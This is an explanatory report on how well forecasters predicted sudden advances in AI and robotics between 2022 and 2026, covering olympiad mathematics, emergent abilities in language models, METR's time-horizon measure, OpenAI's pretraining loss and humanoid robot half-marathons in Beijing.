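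The 2026 olympiad took place in Shanghai. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that a model from RedNote, a Chinese social media company, achieved the first perfect score by an AI. ABC Color's *IA alcanza puntaje perfecto en Olimpiada Internacional de Matemáticas* (2026) reports a second perfect score, by Huawei. Only seven of the 666 students got perfect scores, according to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026). The same article reports that an American investor gave the problems to four other leading AI systems, and all four scored a perfect 42.

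The best score therefore rose by 7 points a year, or one more problem. This measure makes progress look steady, but it leaves out other improvements, such as the fall in the time needed from days to hours between 2024 and 2025, when the systems also stopped needing people to translate the problems for them. The score has also reached its maximum.

### Scoring the forecasts

Christiano gave 8% probability to an event that happened, so his Brier score for it is (0.08 − 1)² ≈ 0.85 (lower is better). The table shows the others' scores, calculated the same way.

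| Forecaster | Probability of gold by 2025 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | 2.3% | 0.95 |
| Christiano | 8% | 0.85 |
| AI experts in the 2022 tournament | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 0.71 |
| A commenter on Christiano's post | 30% | 0.49 |

All of these forecasts scored worse than a forecast of 50% would have. That doesn't prove they were bad forecasts, because events with an 8% chance should happen about one time in twelve.

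The Brier score also makes the superforecasters look only slightly worse than Christiano, although he gave the outcome three and a half times their probability. Christiano had proposed a measure based on such ratios. Yudkowsky's 16% is twice Christiano's 8%, so Yudkowsky would gain one "bit" of credit from a gold medal. Without one, Christiano would gain only about an eighth of a bit, because his 92% is only slightly more than Yudkowsky's 84%. This measure seems better for comparing forecasts of unlikely events, though a single bit is weak evidence about whose view of AI is right.

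Christiano's other forecast held up, partly because he had defined it carefully. In 2024 AlphaProof solved problem 6, which only five students solved. But under the rule Christiano had set in advance, problem 3 counted as the hardest that year because it was in combinatorics (roughly, the mathematics of counting and arranging things) and problem 6 was in algebra. DeepMind's systems failed on problem 3. In 2025 problem 6 counted as the hardest, and neither company's system solved it. His 4% forecast therefore gets a nearly perfect score of 0.0016.

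The tournament's other AI questions are better evidence than one gold medal. On three questions about benchmarks, including MATH and MMLU, language models did better than most participants expected. Across these and the olympiad question, superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the actual outcomes, and AI experts 24.6%. The four questions aren't independent, since the same improvements in language models affected all of them, but the superforecasters consistently underestimated progress.

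They were not poor forecasters in general. On the 38 questions resolved so far, across all subjects, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no difference in accuracy between superforecasters and experts. Both groups were too optimistic about green hydrogen and about machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air. The typical participant was also no more accurate than two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. Many of the questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities. Expecting little change works well for those, but it worked badly for AI.

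### Why the systems improved

Google had trained Minerva on a large collection of mathematical text. Minerva wrote out its solutions step by step, and Google ran it many times on each problem and took the most common answer. Developers later relied much more on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes the approaches that worked more likely.

For mathematics, the model writes several solutions to a problem whose answer the developers already know, and a program checks each final answer. A correct attempt gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. In a common version of the method, training then makes the steps of each attempt more or less likely in proportion to

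reward − average reward for that problem

Suppose two of eight attempts are correct. The average score is 0.25, so training strengthens the two correct attempts with a weight of 0.75 and weakens the six wrong ones with a weight of 0.25. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing. The model therefore improves most on problems it solves some of the time, and developers can give it harder ones as it gets better. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, learned to reason through reinforcement learning and scored about 95% on MATH. In 2021, Steinhardt had read the forecasters' trend as implying 80% by about 2028.

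A correct final answer doesn't guarantee a correct proof, since a model can guess or make two errors that cancel out. AlphaProof avoided this by writing its proofs in Lean. It practised on a huge number of problems and was rewarded only for proofs in which Lean accepted every step.

Systems also began to use far more computation on each problem. If one attempt has a chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

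1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If each attempt has a 10% chance of being right, twenty attempts give an 88% chance that at least one is, much as a race with more entrants is more likely to have a finisher. The extra attempts help only if the system can tell which one is right. Lean can check this for formal proofs. The 2025 systems wrote in English, so they needed another way to judge their own arguments, which made their result more surprising than if AlphaProof had scored another point or two.

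The 2025 systems did not meet the Grand Challenge's original terms, because they did not use Lean and neither company released its system beforehand. Yudkowsky had objected in advance to the open-source condition, which he thought could make a forecast technically wrong even though the ability existed. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, another bettor's wager from May 2023, dropped the same condition. They were right to worry about it, and Christiano accepted that he had lost.

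### What outsiders could see a year ahead

By the end of July 2024, it was public knowledge that DeepMind's systems had scored at silver-medal level, within a point of gold. They had failed on both combinatorics problems, and solving either would have been enough for gold. That spring, another group had published a geometry program that solved 27 of 30 past olympiad problems, compared with an average of 25.9 for human gold medallists. Two months after the silver result, o1 showed that a general language model could improve greatly by spending longer on a problem.

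Traders on Manifold, a site where people bet with play money, responded quickly to DeepMind's silver result. The page for the market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* links a rise of 20 percentage points to a comment about a leaked and later retracted report of the result, and a rise of 30 to DeepMind's announcement. The price was 69% on the day of the announcement, 25 July 2024, so it was probably near 20% before the leak. One trader said of o1 that solving competition problems might need only more computing time and no special training in mathematics.

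The market's early prices also look good in hindsight, but they are probably weak evidence of forecasting skill. Shortly after the market opened in February 2022, one trader bet the price down from 58% to 40%, still far above the forecasts of Christiano, Yudkowsky and the experts. Few people had traded by then, and correcting a wrong price meant tying up play money for almost four years.

Metaculus has a longer record of forecasts on a stricter question, when an open-source AI would win gold. The median forecast moved from about ten years away to seven after the MATH result of June 2022. By February 2025, Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) had a median of April 2026, with half the probability between February 2025 and March 2028. In early July 2025, just before the gold results, the median was June 2026, according to the related forecasts on Metaculus' *In what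 year will the XTX AI International Math Olympiad main prize* (2023).

Forecasts for a publicly available language model also moved later. The median on Metaculus' *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad* was November 2025 in a copy from December 2024, and January 2026 by early July 2025. Within weeks, the companies announced gold, though with systems that the public could not yet use.

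From July 2024, an attentive outsider could have put the probability of gold in 2025 at roughly two in three. Most mathematicians were following less closely. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes them as shocked in July 2025, because few had expected the programs to improve so quickly. After OpenAI's announcement, the Manifold price rose to 93%, and the market later resolved to yes with Christiano's agreement.

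### From olympiad problems to open ones

Olympiad problems have known solutions, and a clever student can find them in an hour or two. In 2025 it was reasonable to doubt that success on them would carry over to research, where nobody knows the answer or whether current methods can reach it. For comparison, driverless cars had taken 13 years to get from the city race to a public taxi service.

In mathematics the corresponding step took less than a year. In May 2026 OpenAI published a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, a claim open since 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly the same distance apart. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that many mathematicians considered the counterexample AI's most significant result so far. In July an AI model resolved the Jacobian conjecture, a question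 about equations that had been open since 1939. Mathematicians had verified the result by the next morning. Buzzard, who had helped to propose the Grand Challenge seven years earlier, told Fortune (2026) that it was "a big day".

Finding proofs suits AI better than driving taxis because other people or a computer can check a proof, a failed attempt harms nobody, and one success in a thousand tries is enough. Proofs had also become cheap to find. On 1 August OpenAI announced ten results on long-standing problems and estimated that the tokens (units of text) needed to find them would cost about $2,000 in total, according to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge.

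On 6 October OpenAI released 372 more results together. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% were full solutions and 42% came with complete proofs in Lean. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so the model fully solved roughly 6% of them. A forecaster asked about any one of those problems should have bet against the model, even though the release as a whole was among the largest advances ever in mathematics.

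Some of the methods were familiar. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes finding one of his own favourite tricks in the solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". Tim Santens had thought another result was "complete science fiction".

People were solving open problems before this too, so the AI results need a baseline. One comes from a website that lists problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of them changed from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025, although some had been solved years earlier. Many were obscure, so the count is weak evidence about famous problems.

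*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) provides a better comparison. It ranks open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them. Of the 100 most mentioned, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four. The 32 included the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved on 20 November with the company's internal Claude models. Counterexamples, which can be easier to find than general proofs, made up a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

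At the pace of 1992 to 2025, resolving 32 of these problems would have taken more than 34 years. If the six months count as a single step, progress in mathematics jumped more than 33 years ahead of its trend. This is a rough estimate using AI Impacts' method, under which the jump would be a moderate discontinuity.

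## Predicting sudden gains in language models, 2022 to 2026

In June 2022, the month Minerva exceeded the forecasts for MATH, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* argued that some gains can't be predicted by extrapolating from smaller models. Wei, Tay and colleagues, mostly from Google, had collected dozens of tasks on which language models did no better than chance up to a certain size and much better beyond it. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it.

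### A jump in arithmetic

One of the tasks was to add and subtract three-digit numbers and multiply two-digit ones. OpenAI had trained its model GPT-3 in many sizes, up to 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The share of correct answers stayed close to zero over several tenfold increases in training computation, then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA made a similar jump at 68 billion. For sums with four and five digits, GPT-3 needed 175 billion parameters and about 13 times as much training computation as for three digits.

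Anyone who had tested only the smaller models would have had only a flat trend to extrapolate from. Experts also misread flat results. GPT-3 failed at every size on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suggested that the model's design might be the cause. Google's PaLM later passed the same test at 540 billion parameters without the redesign they had proposed. Nagle made the same kind of mistake after the 2004 desert race, when he decided that single-line laser scanners would never work.

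### All-or-nothing scoring

Wei and colleagues suspected that part of the suddenness came from scoring that gave no credit for nearly correct answers. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo made this their main explanation in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They found that over 92% of the apparent jumps in one large collection of tasks occurred under just two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their finding that exact-match scores jump while the probability a model gives to each piece of the right answer rises smoothly and predictably.

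If a model gets each digit of a sum's five-digit answer right with the same probability, independently of the others, its chance of getting the whole answer right is that probability to the fifth power. The same arithmetic applies to a robot that must complete every mile.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Average number of correct digits | Chance of getting the whole sum right |
|---|---|---|
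| 20% | 1 | 0.03% |
| 40% | 2 | 1% |
| 60% | 3 | 8% |
| 80% | 4 | 33% |
| 95% | 4.75 | 77% |

The middle column rises steadily, but someone who marks only whole sums would see no improvement until about the third row. The model also explains why longer sums came later, since more digits mean raising the per-digit accuracy to a higher power. The exact percentages will differ in practice because errors aren't independent, and one missed carry can spoil several digits.

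Jumps on multiple-choice tests are harder to explain by compounding errors, as Wei and colleagues pointed out, because the answer is a single letter. Schaeffer's group replied that these tests also have a threshold. A model that assigns a 30% probability to the right option and 35% to a wrong one gets no marks, but it gets full marks once the two figures swap. When the group scored the probabilities with the Brier score instead, the jumps they examined disappeared.

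Scoring methods do not explain every sudden gain. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and three colleagues reported in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that performance on some tests stayed at chance until a model's general ability to predict text passed a certain level, even when they used the continuous Brier score. Scoring also can't explain why prompting a model to work step by step helped only above roughly 100 billion parameters. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in continuous measurements during training, and notes that Schaeffer's group had accepted that some jumps might be real.

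The more serious problem for forecasting is that a smooth measure doesn't show when the score will jump. Wei and colleagues had checked six of their tasks and found that the probability of the right answer was already improving in small models that scored close to zero, but they couldn't use this to predict the model size at which the score would jump.

### Three ways to see a jump coming

A test of 100 sums can't distinguish a model that succeeds 0.03% of the time from one that never succeeds. Shengding Hu and colleagues dealt with this in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) by having a small model attempt the same problem again and again until it passed. If it passes once in 3,000 attempts, its success rate is about 0.03%. They measured this rate in a series of small models and fitted a curve:

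−ln(success rate) = *c* × *N*^(−*a*)

Here *N* is the number of parameters, and *c* and *a* are constants estimated from the small models. Suppose the success rate is 0.01% at 100 million parameters and 0.1% at 300 million. The left side then falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If it keeps falling by a quarter each time the model triples in size, the success rate will be 0.6% at 900 million parameters and 2% at 2.7 billion. An ordinary 100-question test would probably record no correct answers from the first two models.

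Before training a model with 2.4 billion parameters, Hu's group predicted how well it would write code, and reported that the prediction was off by only 0.05%. But on some tasks the success rate rose faster than the type of curve they used allows, so even very fine measurement did not remove every surprise. The method also needs an automatic way to check answers, and takes too much computation if a model succeeds only once in a billion attempts. The models they tested were small even by 2023 standards.

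For *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto collected the benchmark results of about 100 public models instead of training their own. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so they could summarize each model's results with a few general scores and lose little information. Using only the weaker models, they fitted an S-shaped curve relating these scores to success on a harder task, then checked it against the stronger models. Several jumps that had been considered unpredictable followed such curves. They also used GPT-4's results on simpler tests to predict how well it would do as an agent, carrying out tasks with many steps.

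This approach requires few resources, and outsiders can use it. It relies on general ability translating into success on a task in much the same way for new models as for old ones, and a new training method can change that relationship. It also requires a few models that have already begun to improve on the task.

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Charlie Snell, Eric Wallace, Dan Klein and Sergey Levine made the jump appear in smaller models by fine-tuning them, which means training them further on examples of the task. The more examples they used, the smaller the model at which the jump appeared. They measured this shift for different numbers of examples, then extrapolated to almost none. On four benchmarks where the jump had already happened, this method sometimes correctly predicted whether models trained with up to four times as much computation would succeed.

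Training computation for leading models was growing by about that factor each year, so the warning would have come about a year ahead. That is useful for a safety team, though a warning that comes only "sometimes" is not very reliable.

### Tests on more tasks and on future models

All three groups tested their methods mostly on jumps that had already happened. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho reanalyzed existing data and found that performance scaled predictably in only 39% of cases. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment, such as using different data, could completely change the pattern. These findings are the strongest evidence against treating any single successful prediction as typical.

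In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (February 2025), Govind Pimpale and colleagues tested six forecasting methods on past data, then used one to predict scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs. The method predicts a model's general rating from its release date, then its benchmark score from that rating. They expected the best agents to score 87% by the start of 2026, and models in a simple set-up to score 54%. By then, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had reached about 81%, and about 74% in a simple set-up, so the first forecast was a little high and the second was much too low. The researchers had warned that they might underestimate progress because their method left out the gains from letting models reason for longer.

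Even an accurate forecast of a benchmark score can mislead. A March 2026 study listed in the *Notes* of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found that the software's maintainers would reject roughly half of the recent AI repairs that had passed SWE-bench's tests.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's best-known measure turns pass/fail results on many tasks into one graded number. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, which take skilled people anywhere from a few seconds to many hours. They timed people on the tasks, and used the average time of the successful attempts as each task's length. They then ran each AI system on the tasks and fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

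chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ)

Here *t* is the task's length, measured by how long it takes a person, and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%, so *h* is the system's 50% time horizon. An AI with a four-hour horizon might take only ten minutes to finish a four-hour task, or to fail at it.

If *β* is 1, a system with a one-hour horizon succeeds at 20% of four-hour tasks. Doubling the horizon raises this to 33%, a second doubling to 50%, and a third to 67%. With a pass mark of 50% on four-hour tasks, the system would fail twice before passing, even though its horizon doubled each time.

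Kwa and colleagues found that the horizons of the leading systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019, reaching nearly an hour in early 2025, and that growth might have sped up in 2024. With more tasks and newer models, METR later found a doubling time of about 3.5 months for recent systems (*METR Time Horizons*). At that rate, horizons grow about tenfold a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the earlier rate.

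The two trends lead to very different forecasts within a year. AXRP's *47* (2026), an interview with METR's David Rein, gives the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, as 4 hours and 50 minutes. Extending the older trend by a year from that release gives a horizon of about 16 hours for the best system, and extending the newer one gives about 52 hours.

In November 2026 METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), an update that added much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities kept growing exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that required judgement. When METR asked the models to design new tests for AI systems, for example, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

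### How far to trust the horizon

The time-horizon scale may be uneven. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the AI systems. Going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading systems passed through the easier range in roughly 2023 and 2024, so some of the rapid growth in those years may be an effect of the scale. This effect can't explain the growth in 2025, which was beyond that range.

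The times humans take to complete tasks are also uncertain, because METR has only a few attempts at many tasks and has to estimate the time for tasks nobody completed. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less certain, because a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If horizons double every 3.5 months, that would move the forecast date for a given horizon by about four months. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler could not check without more data.

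The choice of tasks is a bigger limitation for practical forecasts. Most of the tasks have a clear goal and an automatic check, so developers can also use tasks like them in reinforcement learning. An AI with a time horizon of a week on such tasks could not necessarily replace an employee for a week.

### Do AI agents fail at a constant rate?

In 2025, Toby Ord asked whether the model that fits the desert races also fits METR's data. If an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, as measured in human time, then

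chance of success = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

and the 50% horizon *h* is a half-life. An agent with a one-hour half-life succeeds at half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. Ord found that this simple curve, with one number per agent, fitted the data fairly well. Human success fell more slowly on long tasks, perhaps because people notice and correct their mistakes.

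The model also gives the horizon at any level of reliability. An agent would reach 80% success on tasks about a third as long as its half-life, and 99% on tasks about a seventieth as long. If horizons double every seven months, the 99% horizon takes about three and a half years to reach today's 50% horizon.

Ord has since stopped assuming a constant rate. One way to allow for a falling rate is to raise *t*/*h* to a power below 1. The table compares three curves for an agent with a one-hour horizon. METR's curve has *β* = 1, and the last column uses an illustrative power of 0.6.

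| Length of task | METR's curve | Constant failure rate | Falling failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 80% | 84% | 74% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 20% | 6% | 20% |
| 16 hours | 6% | 0.002% | 3% |

A falling failure rate makes success on very long tasks much more likely, so a first success could come years before the constant-rate model predicts. It also makes high reliability harder to reach, which pushes forecasts of dependable use later. With the power of 0.6, the agent would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about 3 seconds, compared with 52 seconds at a constant rate.

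Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and pooling them can make the failure rate appear to fall even if agents don't become more careful as they work. Pooling had the same effect in the data on Proschan's aircraft and the 2005 race vehicles.

### When a smooth trend bends

Graded measures change pace too. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, and found that the best score began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. METR's horizon began to grow 40% faster that October. Three of the four measures that Epoch AI examined accelerated at about the time companies introduced reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before answering. The fourth, which gives models no outside tools and only five attempts to submit working code, showed no change in pace.

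*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous thread begun in 2024, breaks the index down by company. OpenAI's models began improving faster in 2024 and took the lead, while Anthropic's sped up by a similar amount only in late 2025. On this reading, the second bend came from another company adopting the reasoning method, and could have happened without AI accelerating AI research. It would also have been easier to forecast, since OpenAI had already shown what the method could do.

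A much larger bend appeared in November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct next token, averaged over all the tokens, as *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains. A lower loss means better predictions. If a model gave three correct tokens probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%, its loss is (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22)/3, or about 0.77.

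OpenAI measured 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Small gains per token compound, as in the five-digit sum. A year at the old rate makes a model about 9 times as likely to reproduce a typical 100-token passage exactly, and a year at the new rate makes it about 6 million times as likely.

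Extending the old line from February gives a fall of about 0.017 by mid-November, while the new line gives 0.117. A fall of 0.117 would have taken more than five years at the old pace. By AI Impacts' method, the loss was about 4.6 years ahead of its trend, too little to count as even a moderate discontinuity.

Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR now puts the factor between four and ten, depending on how one fits the trend. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could distort the comparison if OpenAI did not correct for it. It also reports that Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

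If the bend is real, it may partly reflect OpenAI catching up. Commenting on METR's analysis in *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from about March 2026 in similar terms. If gw is right, it would be a mistake to extend the fast decline for several years. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly, and its earlier decline had been steadier. This fits gw's account, although the two companies used different data.

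Loss would have been a poor guide to the olympiad result. Mowshowitz points out that it hardly changed between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 in late 2025. In that period, AI systems went from solving school problems to winning a gold medal. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's reply to OpenAI, that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining but doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

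The mismatch was reversed in 2026, when OpenAI's loss showed a bend but, according to Techkoll, neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's showed a matching one. METR's researchers offer the hypothesis that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, so gains in one ability can offset slower progress in the other. A rush of solved mathematics problems did follow the bend, but a steady rise in ability would have produced much the same pattern once it reached the difficulty of research problems.

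### What researchers still disagree about

Evidence since 2022 has narrowed the disagreement over emergent capabilities that Bengio and colleagues describe in the International AI Safety Report of 2026. Many of the original jumps came partly from all-or-nothing scoring, and researchers could have predicted some of them from weaker models. But Lourie's group found that predictable scaling was the exception in the data they examined. A change in training methods can also alter even a smooth trend.

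All three early-warning methods also work only after someone has named the task and built a test for it. Wei and colleagues pointed out that nobody knows the full range of tasks a language model can do, because its developers don't train it for each one separately. When OpenAI published its loss curve, Yudkowsky objected that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. A forecaster with a good test can now often predict a particular jump, perhaps a year ahead, but has no comparable warning for an ability nobody has thought to measure.

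## The humanoid robot half-marathons of 2025 and 2026

Running speed is easy to measure, and humanoid robots have recently become much faster in a short time. On 19 April 2025, 21 of them started a half-marathon (21.1 kilometres) in E-Town, an industrial development zone in southeast Beijing. Six finished, the fastest in 2 hours, 40 minutes and 42 seconds. When the race was held again a year later, the winning robot took 50 minutes and 26 seconds, almost seven minutes less than the human world record.

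The 2025 winner was Tiangong Ultra, a 1.8-metre robot from the Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center. Ngo (2025), in *70% of humanoids fail to finish world's first humanoid half-marathon*, lists breakdowns, overheating and battery failures among the reasons other robots dropped out. Some robots lost their heads or limbs, and crews sprayed others with water to cool them. According to China Today's *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026), operators had to guide the robots for the whole race. The result therefore reflected the operators' performance as well as the robots', as in DARPA's 2015 finals.

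More than 100 teams entered the second race, on 19 April 2026. Lightning, a robot built by the Chinese phone maker Honor, won and found its own way along the course. China Daily's *Honor robots claim top 3 spots at Beijing half marathon* reports that it hit a barricade and fell in the final sprint, and that staff got it going again. The winning pace improved from about 7:37 per kilometre in the first race to 2:23. Jacob Kiplimo of Uganda averaged 2:43 when he set the human record of 57:20 a month before the second race.

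It is unclear how many robots finished in 2026. *Robots outrun humans at Beijing half marathon* (Yang and Li, 2026) reports a record completion rate but gives no figure, and neither does the official announcement, *Who is Winner?* (Beijing government, 2026). The only earlier race had a completion rate of 29%, so a record means only that the 2026 rate was higher. Faster running alone may have raised the rate. If a robot is equally likely to break down in each minute, cutting its time on the course by two-thirds raises a 29% chance of finishing to about 66%. But running faster also heats and strains the joints, so the real benefit was probably smaller.

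### The penalty for remote control

In 2026 the organisers let teams choose between remote control and autonomous navigation. They ranked all the teams together but multiplied the times of remote-controlled robots by 1.2. An official of the Chinese Institute of Electronics said in Xinhua's *Humanoid robot surpasses human half-marathon world record in Beijing* (2026) that the aim was to encourage work on autonomous navigation, which robots will need in daily life. About 38% of the teams chose autonomous navigation.

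The rule decided the winner. Another Honor robot, which was remote-controlled, crossed the line first in 48:19, but its adjusted time was 57:59. That put it behind three self-navigating Honor robots that finished in 50:26, about 51 minutes and about 53 minutes, according to Associated Press' *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record* (2026). The remote-controlled robot would have needed to finish in less than 42:02 to beat Lightning.

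At least four robots beat the human record in real time, so that result doesn't depend on the rule. An easier contest can't explain the improvement either, because the distance was the same and the 2026 course had turns of nearly 90 degrees, slopes of up to 8% and 100 metres of climbing in total. The teams did know the course in advance, though. More than 70 of them took part in a full rehearsal a week earlier, as the Beijing government's *Race to Start This Weekend!* (2026) describes, whereas DARPA's desert teams received their route two hours before the start.

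### What the August 2025 games showed

Four months after the first half-marathon, Beijing hosted the first World Humanoid Robot Games, which included running, football and boxing. Tiangong Ultra won the 100 metres in 21.50 seconds. A robot from Unitree, one of China's largest makers of humanoids, won the 1,500 metres. Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, says in Asia Business Daily's *Chilling to Think They're Catching Up* that the robot can run that distance in "just over 6 minutes".

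| Date | Distance | Best robot | Average speed (metres per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Half-marathon | 2:40:42 | 2.2 |
| August 2025 | 1,500 metres | Just over 6 minutes | About 4.1 |
| August 2025 | 100 metres | 21.50 seconds | 4.7 |
| April 2026 | Half-marathon | 50:26 | 7.0 |
| August 2026 | 100 metres | 8.64 seconds | 11.6 |

The human half-marathon record requires an average speed of 6.1 metres per second. In August 2025, the fastest robot at the games could not manage that speed for 100 metres. A robot that held Unitree's 1,500-metre pace for a whole half-marathon would have needed about 85 minutes. A forecaster relying only on these results would have expected robots to take years to beat the human record.

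Extrapolating the trend gives a different answer. Tiangong Ultra is the best robot to start from because it competed at both events. Beijing government's *World's First Humanoid Robot Half Marathon Kicks off in Beijing* (2025) reports that its top speed had doubled from 6 to 12 km/h, or about 3.3 metres per second. It averaged 66% of that speed in the 2025 race. By August it was averaging 4.7 metres per second over 100 metres, 40% faster than its top speed in April.

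If sprint speeds had kept rising by 1.3 metres per second every four months, and the next half-marathon winner had again averaged 66% of the top sprint speed, the winning time in April 2026 would have been about 74 minutes. If speeds had instead risen by 40% every four months, it would have been about 59 minutes. Both projections are slower than the actual winning time, but the second is close enough to the human record to make beating the record a realistic target. Both rest on two measurements of one robot, and it is easy to choose sensible assumptions after the event. On the evidence available in August 2025, a forecaster might reasonably have given the robots a one in five chance of beating the record the following April.

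The chance should have risen sharply in February 2026, when Zhejiang University and a Shanghai company, JingShi Technology, announced a robot named Bolt with a peak speed of 10 metres per second, as China Daily reported. At 66% of that speed, a half-marathon takes about 54 minutes. Less than a week before the race, Unitree said its H1 robot had also reached 10 metres per second, according to CnTechPost's *Unitree robot hits 10 m/s to break world record* (2026). Outsiders rarely had such public leading indicators for the desert race or for AlphaFold. But both speeds were the makers' own claims about short bursts, and a robot that sprints well may overheat within a few kilometres. By the end of March, a fair forecast would have been somewhat better than even odds.

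### Predictions before the race

After the first race, Smithsonian magazine's *Humanoid Robots Just Raced Alongside Human Runners in a World-First Half-Marathon* said that robots "won't be outrunning us any time soon". This prediction proved wrong within a year, though it was a natural one to make after most entrants had broken down.

People in the industry did much better, although most of their predictions were about sprinting. In October 2025, when the robot record for 100 metres was 21.50 seconds, Wang Chuang, an executive at the robot maker AgiBot, predicted that a robot would beat Usain Bolt's record of 9.58 seconds at the 2026 games (Peng, 2025, *Androids Will Run Faster Than Usain Bolt Next Year, Expert Says*). In March 2026 Unitree's Wang Xingxing said robots might run the distance in under 10 seconds by about the middle of the year. Wang Chuang was right, and Wang Xingxing was right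 or at most about two months early, since robots ran under 10 seconds at the games in August.

The clearest forecast for the half-marathon itself came on 20 March 2026, a month before the race. Tang Jian, chief technology officer of the centre that built Tiangong Ultra, said in Yicai's *Robots to Challenge Human Records at World's Second Marathon for Androids* that several teams were aiming for "around one hour" and would challenge the human record. Tang knew the field and his forecast was useful, but it was still almost ten minutes too slow. He also declined to predict that his own centre would win again.

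None of these predictions included a probability, and nobody, including Metaculus, seems to have published one for the race. The industry forecasters were also selling robots, and a company that predicts a record gets publicity even if it is wrong. Their success is weak evidence that industry forecasts can be trusted in general, since companies have missed many of the dates they predicted for driverless cars.

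### Why the robots got faster

The control method was not new. Engineers build a virtual copy of a robot in a physics simulator and train a policy, a program that turns readings such as joint angles and body tilt into motor commands many times a second. The virtual robot falls over at first, and reinforcement learning then rewards the policy for keeping it upright and moving at the required speed. Simulated falls do no damage, so engineers can run far more practice than they could with a real robot. They then adjust the policy on the real machine.

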